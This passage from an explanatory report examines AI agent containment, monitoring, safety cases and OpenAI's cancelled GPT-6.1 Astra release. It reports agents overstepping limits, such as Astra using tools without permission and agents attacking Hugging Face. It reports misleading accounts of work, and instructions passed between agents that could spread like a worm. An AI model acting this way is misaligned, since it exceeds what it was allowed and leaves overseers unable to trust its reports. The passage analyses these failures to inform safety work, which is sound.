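When developers combine safeguards, each team may tolerate weaknesses in its own work because it expects another team's work to compensate. Developers can guard against this by testing each safeguard with the others switched off, as Anthropic did when it ran Siren without its product safeguards. They also need to test the safeguards together, since Rehberger's result shows that two safeguards can work against each other.

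#### Instructions that pass between agents

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, examined the limits of isolation in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (September 2026). In a passage that Willison quotes, Green (2026) points out that the instructions OpenAI's agents left for one another across separate sandboxes changed what the recipients did. If personal assistants exchanged such instructions through email or shared documents, they would have the components of a worm, a harmful program that spreads by copying itself. Green also cites evidence from OpenAI that models will pass on such instructions, though he had not seen this happen outside tests.

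OpenAI could arguably have prevented the messages by giving each sandbox its own copy of the service instead of letting them share one. That approach works for training runs, where agents have no need to communicate, but not for an assistant whose job is to read email from strangers.

Training and containment could both still slow such a worm. Suppose each hijacked agent passes the instructions to 20 others, and 10% of those obey and pass them on. Each hijacked agent then hijacks two more, and the worm spreads. If training lowers the share that obeys to 4%, each hijacks only 0.8 others on average, and the outbreak eventually dies out. Limiting each agent to 8 contacts would have the same effect even if 10% still obeyed. Green's argument is therefore a good reason not to rely on isolation alone, but containment can help by restricting whom an agent may contact.

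#### Detecting failures

Verma (2026) wrote *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* in December for the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit. She argues that laboratories moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with the models. She concludes that nobody can contain or control what they can't see.

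Delays in detecting and reporting incidents in 2026 support her concern. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, by an executive at the security company Mitiga, reports that a false tip from an Anthropic model to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by Gemini. By the executive's count, about half of the roughly 30 cases that four laboratories disclosed between July and October reached an outside party.

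How quickly staff detect a failure affects how long it continues. If the 10,000 tasks in the invented model are one day's work and the agent's disposition has failed completely, a firm with the leaky sandbox suffers 3,350 harms a day. If staff notice and stop the agent within an hour, the firm suffers about 140 harms. If they take nine days, as OpenAI did to connect its agents with the Hugging Face intrusion, it suffers about 30,000.

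Taken literally, Verma's conclusion is too strong, because a network block stops a connection whether or not anybody is watching. But without detection, staff can't learn that the block has failed. Detection is also of little use if nobody acts on it, as with OpenAI's alert in June. And once an agent has sent a threat or a confidential file, an alert can limit the consequences but can't undo the act.

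### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers took an interest in them. A safety case divides its main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so that critics can find any weak ones.

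In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers make safety cases covering alignment training, containment and monitoring before continuing large training runs. This extends safety cases from deployment to development, which makes sense because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not part of any product. Developers would have to argue that training is safe before going ahead, instead of pausing after an accident, as OpenAI did in August according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

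The invented model shows what such an argument would need. Suppose that a developer claims there will be at most 10 harms in 10,000 tasks. An attempt rate of 0.2%, a permitted share of 30% and a sandbox that lets 5% through would satisfy the claim, with 6.7 harms. The developer would then have to support each number:

- For alignment training, about 1,500 clean and varied test runs would put the 95% upper bound on the attempt rate at 0.2%. If the model had recognised the tests and its true rate was 0.4%, there would be 13.4 harms and the claim would be false.
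- For containment, the developer would need evidence from people and models that had tried to break the sandbox, along with a list of what the agent could do through permitted channels.
- For monitoring, it would have to show that staff would notice if either rate rose during the run, and that they would stop the run in time.

The argument would also have to address correlated failure. Multiplying the two failure rates understates the combined risk if the tasks on which the agent is most likely to misbehave are also the ones on which it finds flaws in the sandbox. A good safety case would therefore use the sandbox's failure rate on the hardest tasks with the most capable model, not on an average task.

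A developer that writes its own safety case has an interest in approving it, especially when a delay would let competitors catch up. The proposal would be much stronger if an independent reviewer could see the evidence and reject the safety case.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the company had planned the release for October. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

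That independence was part of the problem. OpenAI designed the model not to give up easily when it met an obstacle, according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), a Hungarian news article. In tests, the model tried to use a tool or service without proper permission, and it was more inclined to mislead people about what it had or hadn't done. Persistence makes an agent more useful because it keeps working when it hits a software error, but also more dangerous because it may try to get past limits that somebody set on purpose.

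According to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", and also mentioned how it reported its work to users. Containment could have blocked some of the unauthorised access, but it could do little about misleading reports, because an agent must be able to tell users what it has done. OpenAI therefore responded to failed tests of disposition with the strictest form of containment, which is not to release the model.

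The decision shows that these tests can stop a commercially important release. It is less clear where OpenAI draws the line, because Jain's statement gives no failure rate. The Citizen also attributes a UK AI Security Institute result about unrequested simulated cyberattacks to GPT-6.1 Astra, but the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release. Origo reports that, by OpenAI's account, GPT-6 Astra respected more safety limits overall than GPT-5.6 Sol, although it carried out those attacks far more often. Whether a model passes can therefore depend on which tests the developer counts and which safeguards are running.

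According to Origo, OpenAI may train the shelved model's base further, which could produce later models. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version in the same line, did best in Gray Swan's cheating test and never fired the gun in the delivery robot test. Those results don't show whether OpenAI built it from the shelved model or corrected the misleading reports that had helped to stop the earlier release.
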